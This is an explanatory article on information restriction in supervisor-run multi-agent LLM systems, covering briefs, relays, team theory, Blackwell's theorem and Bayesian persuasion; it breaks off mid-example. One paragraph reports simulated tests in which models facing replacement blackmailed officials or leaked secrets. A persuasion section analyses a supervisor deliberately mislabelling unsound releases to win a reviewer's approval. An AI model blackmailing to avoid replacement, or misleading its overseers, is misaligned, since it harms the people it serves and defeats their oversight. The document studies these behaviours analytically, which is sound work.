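# Information restriction in multi-agent AI systems run by a supervisor agent

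## How a supervisor agent controls what specialists know

Many AI systems divide work among several programs, each running on a language model. In one common design, a supervisor program splits the task, gives each part to a specialist and combines the results. The supervisor usually shares only part of its information with each specialist. This is called information restriction, whether or not it is deliberate. It can help by keeping a specialist's assignment short, relevant and easier to follow, but it can also ruin the result if the supervisor leaves out an important detail.

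### Agents, tools and context

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and by itself it only produces more text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as such a model together with surrounding software that lets it carry out tasks on its own. Much of that software consists of tools, which are programs, such as a web search, a file reader or a command line, that the model can call by writing out a request. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a cycle in which the model writes down its reasoning about the current situation, chooses an action and receives the result, repeating these steps until it finishes or cannot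 go on.

The model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. This includes the instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, and any documents or notes that the software has loaded. The model also has general knowledge from training, so an agent acting as a lawyer knows a good deal of contract law before anyone briefs it, but everything it knows about a particular contract comes from its context.

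Each cycle uses up some of the supervisor's limited context, and quality tends to drop before the space runs out. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, uses the term "context rot" for the decline in performance as a conversation fills with less relevant detail, such as test logs and command output. Giving a specialist the work that produces such detail keeps it out of the supervisor's context, which is one of the main reasons to use specialists. Developers still disagree about how often dividing the work this way is worthwhile.

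### How a supervisor system runs

In an invented example, a company is about to ship version 4.2 of its invoicing software, and a supervisor must decide whether the release is sound. It has three specialists: a tester, a security reviewer and a lawyer. When customers export their invoices, the new version returns a download link instead of sending the file itself. After a long exchange with the product team, the supervisor's context holds the code changes, last night's test log and the contract with the largest customer. It also holds an engineer's message mentioning that the links work without a login for thirty days, and a manager's remark that security "already looked at this".

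The supervisor splits the question into parts that separate agents can answer. It then writes each specialist a brief, which contains the instruction and any background. Each specialist works through its own cycle of thoughts, actions and observations, and sends back a report. The supervisor then weighs the reports and writes the answer. Companies already suggest very similar uses. For example, a sample program in OpenAI's *Multi-agent* reviews a code change with one agent for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests, and has the main agent reconcile conflicting findings.

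A supervisor calls a specialist much as it would call any other tool. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, shows this in a tutorial with a calendar specialist and an email specialist. The supervisor can call the calendar specialist through a tool named "schedule_event", with a request in plain English. The specialist converts "next Tuesday at 2pm" into the exact format the calendar software needs, makes the booking and replies with a confirmation. The supervisor never sees the booking tool or the steps in between.

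The supervisor also gives the user the final answer. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this arrangement with a handoff, in which a specialist takes over the conversation and answers the user directly. Reid and colleagues point out a drawback of keeping control in one place. The specialists generally cannot see the full task, so if the supervisor splits it badly, the mistake affects every specialist downstream.

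### Briefs, reports and messages between specialists

Information moves through three channels in such a system, and the supervisor controls each to a different degree. The system's information policy is the rule that determines what each agent sees and in how much detail.

A supervisor has the most control over the brief it gives a specialist. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a specialist ordinarily starts with a fresh context, so it does not see the user's conversation or the files the main agent has already read. This practice is called context isolation. Anthropic warns developers that the text of the brief is the only content they can pass down, so it has to include any file paths, error messages and earlier decisions the specialist needs. In its pure form, the new context holds only the brief, but real products add some standing material. According to Anthropic, Claude Code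 adds the project's instruction file and a snapshot of the state of the code, among other things.

Specialists choose what to report back to the supervisor, within whatever format the designers set. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), each specialist returns a short summary of the result, any files or references it produced, and error messages if it failed. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), specialists fill in a template with a statement of facts (what they have found, completed, ruled out or left unresolved), the evidence, and a request to finish, to stop, or to revise the task or its resources. The option to request a revision matters for information restriction because it lets a specialist object to a bad brief.

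In most designs, a specialist gives the supervisor only its report, not the work behind it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a system in which agents try to prove software correct. This system also records each specialist's entire transcript, including every tool call, for the supervisor. The supervisor can send out a new specialist with fresh advice or resume an earlier one from its exact context.

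In the simplest supervisor systems, specialists cannot message one another, so a finding by the security reviewer reaches the lawyer only if the supervisor includes it in the lawyer's next brief. A shortened account of earlier work, passed on in place of the full record, is called a relay. Other systems let specialists message one another directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental mode in which the supervisor names every teammate, and any teammate can message any other by name. The supervisor still decides who is on the team but no longer controls everything the teammates tell one another. OpenAI's version gives agents an action that lists all the agents in the system and the last task message each received, so a specialist can find out what its colleagues are working on without asking.

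### Three policies for the brief

Designers mostly choose among three policies for the brief. Under an instruction-only policy, the specialist gets only the subtask. Under a curated-context policy, it also gets background that the supervisor has selected and shortened for that subtask. Under a full-record policy, it gets everything the supervisor has. The security reviewer in the release case might receive the following:

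| Policy | What the security reviewer receives |
| :- | :- |
| Instruction only | "Review the export feature in version 4.2 for security vulnerabilities. Rate each issue by severity." |
| Curated context | The same instruction, plus: "The feature now returns a download link in place of the file. Links open without a login and stay live for thirty days. The files contain customers' bank details. The code is in the export folder." |
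| Full record | The same instruction, plus the supervisor's whole conversation: code changes, test log, customer contract, the engineer's message, and the manager's remark that security "already looked at this" |

With the instruction alone, the reviewer has to work out from the code that the links need no login, and it might not. The curated brief states that fact but omits the contract, because the supervisor assumed only the lawyer needed it. Suppose the contract requires that only named staff can open files with bank details. The reviewer might rate the open links a minor issue because nobody is likely to guess the addresses. The lawyer, whose brief doesn't mention logins, might find the contract in order. Each specialist would have done its job properly, but the release would still break the contract unless the supervisor put the two facts together. The full record gives the reviewer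 both facts, along with a long test log to read and a manager's assurance that might make it less thorough.

All three policies are in use. LangChain's specialists receive only the supervisor's request by default, but developers can add the conversation history for requests such as "schedule it for the same time tomorrow", which make no sense without it. Ruan and colleagues built their system around curated context, with the supervisor selecting the most relevant background for each subtask and filtering out what might distract. Anthropic's advice on briefing a security reviewer is also a form of curation. Its sample brief gives the location of the code, three things to focus on, one fact about how the application stores login tokens, and the format for the findings.

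An agent that takes over in a handoff normally sees the full message history. In the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, the history passed on by default leaves out only the system messages (the standing instructions to each agent), and developers can filter the rest, according to the framework's *Multi Agent* documentation. Claude Code offers the same thing within a supervisor system through a fork, a specialist that inherits the entire conversation. Anthropic recommends a fork when any other specialist would need too much background to be useful. The main agent can start forks on its own, so how much specialists see can vary between subtasks in the same product.

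Copying the supervisor's whole history to every specialist costs more money because each specialist has to process the whole record again. In a forum thread, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a Codex user compared two machines with the same setup. One had started 360 specialists from a long-running conversation, the other 352 from a new session, and the first machine used 2.6 times as much of its allowance. Another user read the source code and concluded that Codex copies most of the parent agent's history by default. These two users' investigations are weak evidence of how Codex behaves in general.

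### Choice, lack of room and accident

A supervisor, or its designer, sometimes leaves material out of a brief on purpose. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend giving a code reviewer the changes to the code but not the builder's account of them. According to the slides, a fresh context makes the reviewer more independent, though not smarter, because the reviewer has no earlier approval to defend. In the release case, that independence would be a reason to keep the manager's remark out of every brief. Speed and cost can also justify an omission. Claude Code's built-in search agent starts without the project's instruction file, on the reasoning that the main agent still has those rules when it reads the results.

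A specialist's context is limited by its own model, so a supervisor that hands work to a cheaper model may be unable to pass on everything it holds. A single agent can run into the same limit on a long job. Zhu and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. Truncation cuts the oldest messages regardless of importance, so it may delete a rule the user set at the start while keeping trivial recent log entries. Compaction replaces the history with a summary. It works better when the summary keeps the rules and decisions that still apply, which depends on the summarising model identifying them.

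Information can also be lost by accident. LangChain describes a common case in which a specialist runs its tools, gets the results and leaves them out of its final message. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) gives the example of a summarising agent that leaves out a critical warning when it compresses information. A finding that reaches the supervisor can still be lost, because the supervisor may summarise the report again when it writes to the user. Limited space often leads to these accidents. The limit forces the system to drop something, but nobody chose to drop the thirty-day links.

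These causes are hard to tell apart. A security brief without the contract reads the same whether the supervisor left it out to focus the reviewer on the code, ran out of space or omitted it by mistake. The cause does affect how easy it is to fix the gap. A supervisor that withholds the contract on purpose still has it and can send it later. But compaction errors, as Zhu and colleagues note, are silent, and once the original history is gone, no agent can recover what the summary missed. The specialist may also have few ways to ask for missing information. In Claude Code, a fork is the only kind of specialist that keeps the tool for asking the user questions.

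### What an agent is told and what it can look up

A specialist with tools may be able to look up what its brief leaves out, so a short brief does not by itself restrict what the specialist knows. Ruan and colleagues describe every agent as a list of four parts, Φ = (I, C, T, M). The instruction (I) and the context (C) make up the brief, which is what the agent is told. The tools (T) and the model (M) determine what the agent can do, including what it can find out. Their supervisor sets all four each time it creates a specialist, so it can restrict the brief and the tools separately.

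Products differ considerably in which tools they give specialists. OpenAI gives each specialist its own context, but when the job involves files, all the agents share one file system, and specialists inherit the main agent's web search settings and its connections to many outside services. If the customer contract is in a shared folder, the security reviewer can still find it when the brief leaves it out, but has to think to look for it. In another of OpenAI's examples, two specialists each summarise one set of release notes. The agents have no files or configured tools, so the brief determines what each specialist has to work with.

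Claude Code lets the developer set a list of tools for each kind of specialist. A specialist gets no sign that an unlisted tool exists, not even an error message. A supervisor might also paste one clause of the contract into the lawyer's brief without giving the lawyer access to the contract itself. The lawyer would then have the clause but could not check how page two defines "named staff".

Both kinds of limit have precedents in computer science. David Parnas argued in 1972 that programmers should divide software into modules that each hide a design decision from the others, so that a change inside one module does not disturb the rest. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the access rights that the job requires. The short brief is closer to Parnas's information hiding, and the short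 list of tools is closer to least privilege. The comparison with Parnas is imperfect because programmers specify the interface between his modules in advance, while a supervisor writes each brief afresh and has to guess what the specialist will need.

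## Theory for agents with one goal: what withheld information costs

When a brief leaves out the customer contract, the final decision may be worse, and statistics and economics offer ways to measure how much worse. The theory starts from an ideal case in which all the agents want the same result and use their information perfectly. Extra information can't hurt such agents, so the only reason to withhold it is that sending and reading it uses resources.

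### Teams that share a goal

In the 1950s the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of what they called teams, groups whose members share a goal but see different things and make different decisions. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) presented the theory as a first step towards a scientific analysis of organisations. Radner and Marschak (1955) treated the problem at length in *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper that appeared in a statistics journal in 1962.

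Team members agree on their rules before anyone observes anything. Each rule sets what a member will do for every observation they might make. The payoff depends on the true state of the world and everyone's combined decisions. In the release case, the security reviewer's rule might be to report "open" if the download links need no login. The lawyer's rule might be to report "restricted" if the contract limits who can open files with bank details. The supervisor blocks the release if it receives both words. One word from each specialist is enough only because somebody designed the rules to fit together.

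Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) describes the central problem of team theory as choosing both what the members observe and how they decide. The first choice is an information policy. An extra observation never lowers the best payoff a team can reach, because the member who receives it can ignore it.

Finding the best rules is much harder. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that simple linear rules are optimal when every random quantity follows a normal distribution and costs are quadratic. John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans later proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues write that some of these problems are more manageable when any agent whose information depends on a colleague's action can also see what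 that colleague saw. A relay usually breaks this condition. For example, the lawyer might read the supervisor's summary of the tester's work without seeing the test log.

A short brief need not make the team's decisions any worse, though. A sufficient statistic is a compressed version of an observation that still allows the best possible decision. If all that matters about the export code is whether the links need a login, one sentence can replace the whole folder. But it is hard for a supervisor to know in advance that nothing else in the folder matters.

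### Blackwell's theorem

The mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is better than another for every possible decision. He called a source of evidence an experiment. Mathematically, an experiment is a list of how likely each result is in each possible state of the world.

Suppose a test log can look clean, mixed or bad. The chances are 60%, 30% and 10% for a sound release, and 10%, 30% and 60% for an unsound one. A relay reports a clean log as "pass" and a bad log as "fail", and flips a coin to decide how to report a mixed one. It therefore reports "pass" for 75% of sound releases and 25% of unsound ones. The numbers come from an example in QuantEcon's lecture notes *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*. The relay's report is a garbling of the log, meaning a message that someone could produce from the log alone by dropping detail or adding noise.

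If sound and unsound releases are equally common, a clean log raises the chance that the release is sound to about 86%, a mixed log leaves it at 50%, and a bad log lowers it to about 14%. Someone who reads only the relay can put that chance at either 75% or 25%. As QuantEcon explains, a garbling moves beliefs back towards their starting point, and no later processing can restore the information it discarded.

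Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that an experiment is at least as good as any garbling of it, for any decision and any losses from getting it wrong. This is because anyone who has the log can produce the relay from it and then do whatever a reader of the relay would have done. The converse is harder to prove. It states that if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved this only for two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof that also covered experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

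Blackwell's theorem leaves many pairs of messages unranked. If one relay covers only security and another covers only the contract, neither is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the decision. A supervisor choosing between two short briefs will often face such a pair.

### No network beats an ideal reader of everything

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies this reasoning to systems of language models. In the March 2026 version of the model, each agent is a node in a graph, and arrows show who sends messages to whom. All agents see a common signal, such as the user's request, and some also have private signals, such as a document that only one specialist has opened. Each message is a garbling of what its sender knows.

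Their main result is that without new signals from outside, no such network can do better than one ideal decision-maker who sees every signal. The argument follows Blackwell's. The network's final answer depends on the world only through the signals that entered it, so the ideal decision-maker could simulate the network and copy its answer, and might find a better one. The result holds for any number of agents and any arrangement of debate, voting or review among them.

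A network can still do better than any of its members, as the reviewer and the lawyer do when they combine what they know about the links and the contract. But if all the agents read the same file, a tenth agent adds no new evidence and can help only if the others have misread the file.

### The price of a relay

Any accuracy lost through a relay is measurable when agents state their conclusions as probabilities. Let Y equal 1 if the release is sound and 0 if it isn't. Let p be the probability that it is sound given the full record X, and q the probability given only the relay M.

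Under squared error, an agent's penalty is the squared difference between its stated probability and Y. The relay then raises the expected penalty by

cost = E[(p − q)²],

where E means the average over all cases. In words, the cost is the mean squared shift in belief when the reader gets the relay in place of the record. No other term appears because Y differs from p only by chance, and that chance is unrelated to anything in the relay.

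Under logarithmic loss, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes are very expensive. The cost becomes

cost = I(Y; X | M),

the conditional mutual information. With logarithms to base two, this is the number of bits about Y that a reader of the relay could still learn from the full record. It gives an exact meaning to relay information loss.

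In an invented example, the supervisor's evidence gives the release either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of being sound, equally often. The supervisor sends one word, "sound" or "unsound", to the specialist that publishes releases. The word misreports the supervisor's conclusion 10% of the time, perhaps because a summarising step garbled it. A specialist that reads "sound" should infer a 90% chance that the supervisor's belief was 0.9 and a 10% chance that it was 0.1. Its own belief that the release is sound should then be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After "unsound" it should be 0.18.

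| | Full record | One-word relay | Cost of the relay |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Belief that the release is sound | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.82 or 0.18 | |
| Expected squared error | 0.09 | 0.1476 | 0.0576 |
| Expected logarithmic loss | 0.469 bits | 0.680 bits | 0.211 bits |

The mean squared shift is also 0.0576. The relay is right in nine cases out of ten, and the belief then moves by only 0.08, from 0.9 to 0.82 or from 0.1 to 0.18. When the relay is wrong, the belief moves by 0.72. The average of the squares is 0.9 × 0.0064 + 0.1 × 0.5184 = 0.0576, and the rare errors account for nine-tenths of it. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these figures.) The record held about 0.53 bits of information about the release, and the relay lost roughly 40% of it.

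The shortness of the message caused no loss here. A word that was always right would be a sufficient statistic and lose no information, because the supervisor's belief can take only two values. If it could take many values, even a perfectly accurate word would lose some information.

How much the loss matters depends on the decision. Suppose publishing a sound release gains 1 unit, publishing an unsound one loses 1, and holding a release back gains nothing. The specialist earns 0.4 units on average with the full record and 0.32 with the relay. If an unsound release instead loses 6 units, publishing makes sense only when the chance that the release is sound exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86. The full record sometimes puts that chance at 0.9, so it is still worth 0.15 units on average. With the relay the chance never exceeds 0.82, so the specialist never publishes and the relay is worth nothing.

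### Rereading the reports and reopening the records

Ao and colleagues' October 2026 version adds the option of going back to the original records and tests the limit with language models. They split an agent's risk of a wrong decision into the lowest risk its information allows and the extra risk from using that information badly. Reviewing the same reports can reduce only the extra risk, while reading another record can lower the minimum.

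The test used eight scheduling problems, each with four to eight tasks. There was too little shared capacity to do all the work, but some tasks might have an outside provider. A specialist read the record for each task and reported only whether one particular provider was available. A planner that relied on these reports got five of the eight plans right. A fresh reviewer who received the plan and the same reports also got five right. Another fresh reviewer, who could request complete records, got all eight right after opening 2.25 records on average.

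Ao and colleagues then calculated the lowest chance of error that anyone could have achieved from the reports alone. It averaged 0.454, and both the planner and the report-only reviewer reached that limit in every case, so the reviewer had no mistakes in reasoning to correct. There were only eight cases, and the problems were small enough for the agents to reason about perfectly, which is unlikely in most real work. In a messier task, a second look at the same reports might well catch a mistake.

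In the same study, the content of the reports mattered more than their length. For example, a service centre might have twelve appointments, regular capacity for eleven, and possibly an outside provider for each appointment. A specialist limited to a yes-or-no answer could report whether one named provider is free, which sometimes settles the plan at once. It could instead report whether any provider is free, and the supervisor would then know where to look but not whom to call. Both answers are equally short and accurate. Ao and colleagues proved that for a broad class of such allocation problems, an optimal system needs only these two kinds of report, or versions of them with a few more options.

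They also showed that identical specialists should sometimes get different instructions. Suppose each record has a 40% chance of listing no provider and a 10% chance of listing the most likely one. If the supervisor needs one provider, exactly two specialists should report whether anyone is free, and the rest should report on a named provider, regardless of team size. In a calculation with 128 tasks and a shortage of 32, the best mix of instructions required an average of 24.1 further record reads, compared with at least 32 when every specialist got the same instruction.

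Language models confirmed the pattern on 24 small scheduling problems. The supervisor got every plan correct, but the amount of rereading varied:

| What the specialists reported | Correct plans | Records reopened per plan |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Whether one named provider was free | 24 of 24 | 1.458 |
| Whether any provider was free | 24 of 24 | 1.583 |
| The calculated mix of both | 24 of 24 | 1.000 |

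On 12 further problems with unequal workloads and reading costs, the mix had a slightly higher cost than giving all specialists of one type the same instruction (6.083 against 5.833). The mix has a lower expected cost, so this result was due to chance in a small sample.

Two reports can also be more useful when they cover different information. Suppose a supervisor needs a time slot when two providers are both free. There are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each provider is free in only one. Each provider's specialist reports one digit of that slot's number. If both report the first digit and the digits match, ten slots remain possible, and the supervisor may need ten checks. If one reports the first digit and the other reports the last, only one slot remains possible, and two checks are enough.

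Judging reports by how often they allow an immediate answer can therefore be misleading. In another of Ao and colleagues' models, most requests need one of several dedicated resources, and a few can use a backup hidden in one of many locations. In one example, there are ten dedicated resources and 1,024 locations, and one request in 22 is for the backup. The report that allows the most immediate answers lists which dedicated resources are free. It leaves less than 5% of requests without an immediate answer, but finding the backup could take 1,023 checks. A report of the same length that gives the backup's location leaves nearly half of requests without an immediate answer, but no request needs more than one check. Most of this advantage disappears if the supervisor can easily open the full record in one step, so a short report is much less risky when the specialist keeps its notes and the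 supervisor can ask for them.

### What the theorem leaves out

The ideal decision-maker reads a thousand pages as easily as one, but real models read long contexts imperfectly. In Ao and colleagues' terms, a longer context can lower the minimum risk but raise the extra risk by more. In the release example, the relay adds 0.0576 to the squared error. But if the full record confused the publishing specialist so much that it answered 0.5 every time, its squared error would be 0.25, compared with 0.1476 with the one-word relay. The theorem therefore measures how much error an omission adds, but it doesn't show that supervisors should pass everything on. Leaving information out helps if the gain in clarity reduces error by more than the omission adds. The information-bottleneck model, discussed with the experiments on handoffs, treats this as a trade-off between compression and relevance.

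The no-gain result also applies only when no new evidence enters the system, and specialists with tools often bring some in. A tester that runs the export feature learns something that was in no agent's context, so its report is not a garbling of what the supervisor already had. If a system of specialists outperforms a single agent, it may have found more evidence or made better use of what it had, so a fair comparison would give the single agent the same tools.

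A third assumption is that everyone wants the same thing. Groves doubted this for large organisations in *Incentives in Teams* (1973), since employees far down the hierarchy may pursue different goals, especially if their leaders can't monitor them. When goals differ, telling an agent more can leave the others worse off.

### A supervisor that tracks its beliefs by Bayes' rule

The formulas for the loss from a relay assume that the reader correctly accounts for the relay's reliability. A specialist that took the word "sound" at face value would assign a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.82, and its expected squared error would rise from 0.1476 to 0.154. This increase is small but would grow with less reliable relays or with several in a row.

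Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues proposed in *Position* (May 2026) that the supervisor should weigh the evidence. They argue that language models don't reliably update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, and that making them do so would take a great deal of computation. The software that coordinates the models can follow the rule more easily, because it only has to track a few quantities that matter for the task. In one of their examples, a supervisor investigating an outage assigns probabilities to a memory leak, a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) and a change in an outside service. It treats each specialist's message as noisy evidence about these causes.

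After each message, the supervisor updates its belief by the rule

new belief in h ∝ old belief in h × (probability of this message if h is true)^α,

and then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to one. The weight α reflects how reliable the specialist is, and a value below one weakens its influence. The supervisor would learn the message probabilities from past tasks with known outcomes, and it would adjust the weights according to how well each specialist had predicted those outcomes. In the release example, the word "sound" at face value favours a sound release by nine to one. A weight of about 0.69 reduces this to roughly 4.6 to one, which gives the correct belief of 0.82.

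The supervisor can use the same beliefs to decide when to ask for more information. Papamarkou and colleagues propose that it consult another specialist only when the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the cost. Suppose an unsound release loses 6 units. After the word "sound", checking the full record is worth 0.27 units, because there is a 90% chance that the record will support publishing, and publishing would then have an expected gain of 0.3. After "unsound", the check is worth 0.03. If the check costs 0.1, the system should check after "sound" and hold the release back without checking after "unsound".

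The proposal also applies directly to relays. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest replacing the whole interaction history with a compact set of beliefs, as an approximate sufficient statistic. This would save a lot of context, but a belief about one question may be useless for another. For example, the lawyer can't work out who may open the files from a 0.82 probability that the release is sound.

Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that shared evidence is a serious difficulty. Suppose two specialists read the same one-word relay and both report "sound". A supervisor that treated the reports as independent would raise its belief from 0.82 to about 0.95, which is higher than the original evidence justified. They recommend smaller updates when sources overlap, and passing the decision to a human when the supervisor's confidence is poorly supported. To do either, the supervisor has to keep track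 of which specialists saw the same material.

Papamarkou and colleagues offer their examples as starting points for design and accept that ordinary prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks. They also concede that there is little evidence so far that the lack of explicit probabilities is what limits current systems.

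## Theory for agents with different goals: how disclosure changes behaviour

Telling an agent more does no harm if it shares its team's goal, because it can ignore any fact it doesn't need. But an agent with its own goal may use the same fact to benefit itself in a way that harms the others. Economists study this problem in a field called information design, which covers what to disclose to decision-makers in order to influence what they do. The field's results apply to a supervisor system only if the specialists act as though they had goals of their own.

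### Where a specialist's own goals could come from

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that specialist agents sometimes have different goals from the supervisor, and that designers should apply the economics of delegation. In this theory, a principal, here the supervisor, gives a task to an agent that has information the principal lacks and may want a different result. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal intended and what it gets. Moral hazard arises when the principal can't observe what the agent does, as when an employee slacks off unsupervised. Adverse selection arises when the principal can't tell what kind of agent it has, much as a used-car buyer can't see defects the seller hides.

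The argument requires both hidden information and conflicting goals, and there is a strong case that the first condition holds. Each specialist reads files and tool results that never reach the supervisor, and sending the supervisor everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. Rauba and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so even a complete transcript can mislead. Designers can still let the supervisor see some of what specialists do, as in the proof-writing system that keeps every specialist's transcript for its supervisor.

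There is less evidence for conflicting goals. Rauba and colleagues rely mainly on simulated tests in which a model faced replacement or had a goal that clashed with its employer's. Some models then blackmailed officials or leaked sensitive information to competitors. The test designers had deliberately created these conflicts. In most studies of this kind, the model also answers to a human, which is very different from spending ten minutes reviewing one subtask for another model.

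The theory also applies to milder conflicts, which don't require an agent to have a secret plan. For example, a security reviewer limited to twenty tool calls has a reason to skip a tedious check. A tester told to get the tests passing has a narrower goal than a supervisor that wants a sound release.

Economic models also assume that agents pursue their goals consistently. Rauba and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that developers train language models to optimise an objective. But they argue that models also pick up goals nobody gave them. If that is right, the training objective is a poor guide to what a specialist will do, and a designer can't easily work out which incentives would change its behaviour.

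The usual economic remedy is to change the agent's rewards. In Rauba and colleagues' example, a miner finds gold with probability 2/3 when working hard and 1/3 when slacking. The employer gets $2,000 from a find and $500 otherwise. On a flat wage, the miner slacks and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for each find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises that profit to about $1,433. It is unclear what could serve as a bonus for a specialist that exists for one subtask. But the supervisor controls the specialist's brief, and *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) treats persuasion as a principal-agent problem in which the principal influences the agent through information instead of payment.

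### Persuading a reviewer that knows the rule

Suppose a supervisor wants every release approved, but a reviewer makes the decision. Both know that 30% of releases are sound. The reviewer cares only about being right, so it approves a release if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. If the supervisor says nothing, the reviewer rejects everything. If the supervisor always reveals whether a release is sound, the reviewer approves the 30% that are.

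The supervisor can do better with a rule that deliberately mislabels some unsound releases. Under this rule, it says "go" for every sound release and for three in seven of the unsound ones, and "stop" for the rest. Out of 100 releases, the reviewer hears "go" for 30 sound and 30 unsound ones. A release marked "go" is therefore exactly 50% likely to be sound, and the reviewer approves all 60.

| Supervisor's rule | Releases approved | Reviewer's decisions that are right |
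| :- | :- | :- |
| Say nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Reveal the truth | 30% | 100% |
| "Go" for all sound and 3/7 of unsound releases | 60% | 70% |

The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor chooses an investigation to put before a judge. The reviewer knows the rule and why the supervisor chose it, and it updates its beliefs correctly. It makes the best decision it can with the information it gets, but it is right no more often than if it had heard nothing.

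Under Bayes' rule, the only limit on the supervisor is that the reviewer's beliefs must average to the prior. Here the reviewer's belief is 0% after "stop", which it receives 40% of the time, and 50% after "go", which it receives 60% of the time. The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the prior.

Kamenica and Gentzkow turned this into a general method. They plot the supervisor's expected payoff against the reviewer's belief. In this case the graph is flat at 0 up to a belief of 50%, where it jumps to 1. They then draw the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. The curve's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff that any disclosure rule can achieve. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief rises from 0 to 50%, so its height at the prior of 30% is 0.6.

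How much the supervisor should disclose depends on the shape of the graph of its payoff against the reviewer's belief. If the graph curves upwards, full disclosure is best, and if it curves downwards, disclosing nothing is best. When the supervisor and reviewer have the same goal, the graph never curves downwards, so full disclosure is best, as in team theory.

All this depends on commitment, meaning that the supervisor can't change the rule after seeing a particular release. Without commitment, a supervisor with an unsound release would always prefer to say "go". The reviewer would expect this and ignore the word, and approvals would fall to zero. According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), the value of commitment is tied to randomness, and the prosecutor gains from commitment exactly because the best investigation is partly random. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that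 a sender who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so 60% is an upper limit.

Selective reporting can sometimes take the place of commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a sender who runs a test several times and reveals only the best result. If the test is designed to allow for this selection, the reader can have the same beliefs as under a committed rule. For example, suppose a test passes every sound release and about 24% of unsound ones, and the supervisor always runs it twice and reports the better result. An unsound release then gets a "go" three times in seven, as before. The reviewer has to know how many runs to expect. A reviewer that assumed a single run would put the chance that a "go" release is sound at about 64%, when it is 50%.

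### Several specialists and the obedience condition

A supervisor with several specialists has to consider how each will respond, both to what it is told and to what it expects the others to do. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) shows that a designer, here the supervisor, can simplify this problem by sending each agent only a recommended action. Any richer message would still lead the agent to some action, so the designer can recommend that action directly.

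The recommendations must be ones that the agents would choose to follow. For each agent, each recommended action a and each alternative b, this obedience condition requires

expected payoff from a ≥ expected payoff from b,

where the agent bases both expectations on its own information and on having been told to do a. The condition is linear in the probabilities of the recommendations, so a computer can find the best rule by linear programming.

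In Bergemann and Morris's main example, a government wants a firm to invest. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. Investing earns the firm 0.55 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones. The government's best obedient rule is to recommend investment whenever conditions are good and 55% of the time when they are bad. When told to invest, the firm expects to break even, so it complies.

The government has less influence over a firm that gets its own private signal about conditions, provided the signal is accurate enough. A signal that is right 60% of the time is too weak to affect the firm's decision, so the government's influence stays the same. As the signal becomes more accurate, the government can induce fewer outcomes, and it has no influence if the signal is perfect. The same applies to a specialist with good tools. If the security reviewer can open the test log, the supervisor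 gains little by leaving the log out of the brief.

With two firms, it also matters whether they receive the same message. Suppose each firm earns an extra 0.05 if both invest. Under Bergemann and Morris's formulas, a shared message can get each firm to invest in about 63% of bad cases, compared with 61% for separate messages that overlap as little as possible. If each firm instead loses 0.05 when both invest, separate messages do better, with 50% compared with 48% for a shared message. This suggests a supervisor should use a common brief for specialists whose work is worth more when they act together, and separate briefs when one specialist's effort makes another's less useful. The differences are small here because the firms barely affect each other.

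Real systems often work in several steps, with each agent's action changing the next agent's situation. *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* (Sun and Nayyar, 2025) extends the obedience condition to a designer who sends private messages at every step. If the agents care only about their immediate reward, the method finds the designer's best strategy by working backwards from the last step. If the agents look ahead, it finds messages that they will act on as intended, but that may not be the best for the designer. The method also assumes that what everyone can infer from the shared record doesn't depend on the strategies in use.

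### When silence improves the result

Withholding information can also help the whole system, not just a supervisor pursuing its own goals. In an invented example, 30% of releases have a fault. Checking a release reduces a reviewer's payoff by 1, and catching a fault adds 4. A check always finds a fault if there is one.

An earlier, less reliable check has passed half of the releases. Of those, 10% have a fault, compared with 50% of the ones that failed. The supervisor knows the earlier result and has to decide whether to include it in the reviewer's brief.

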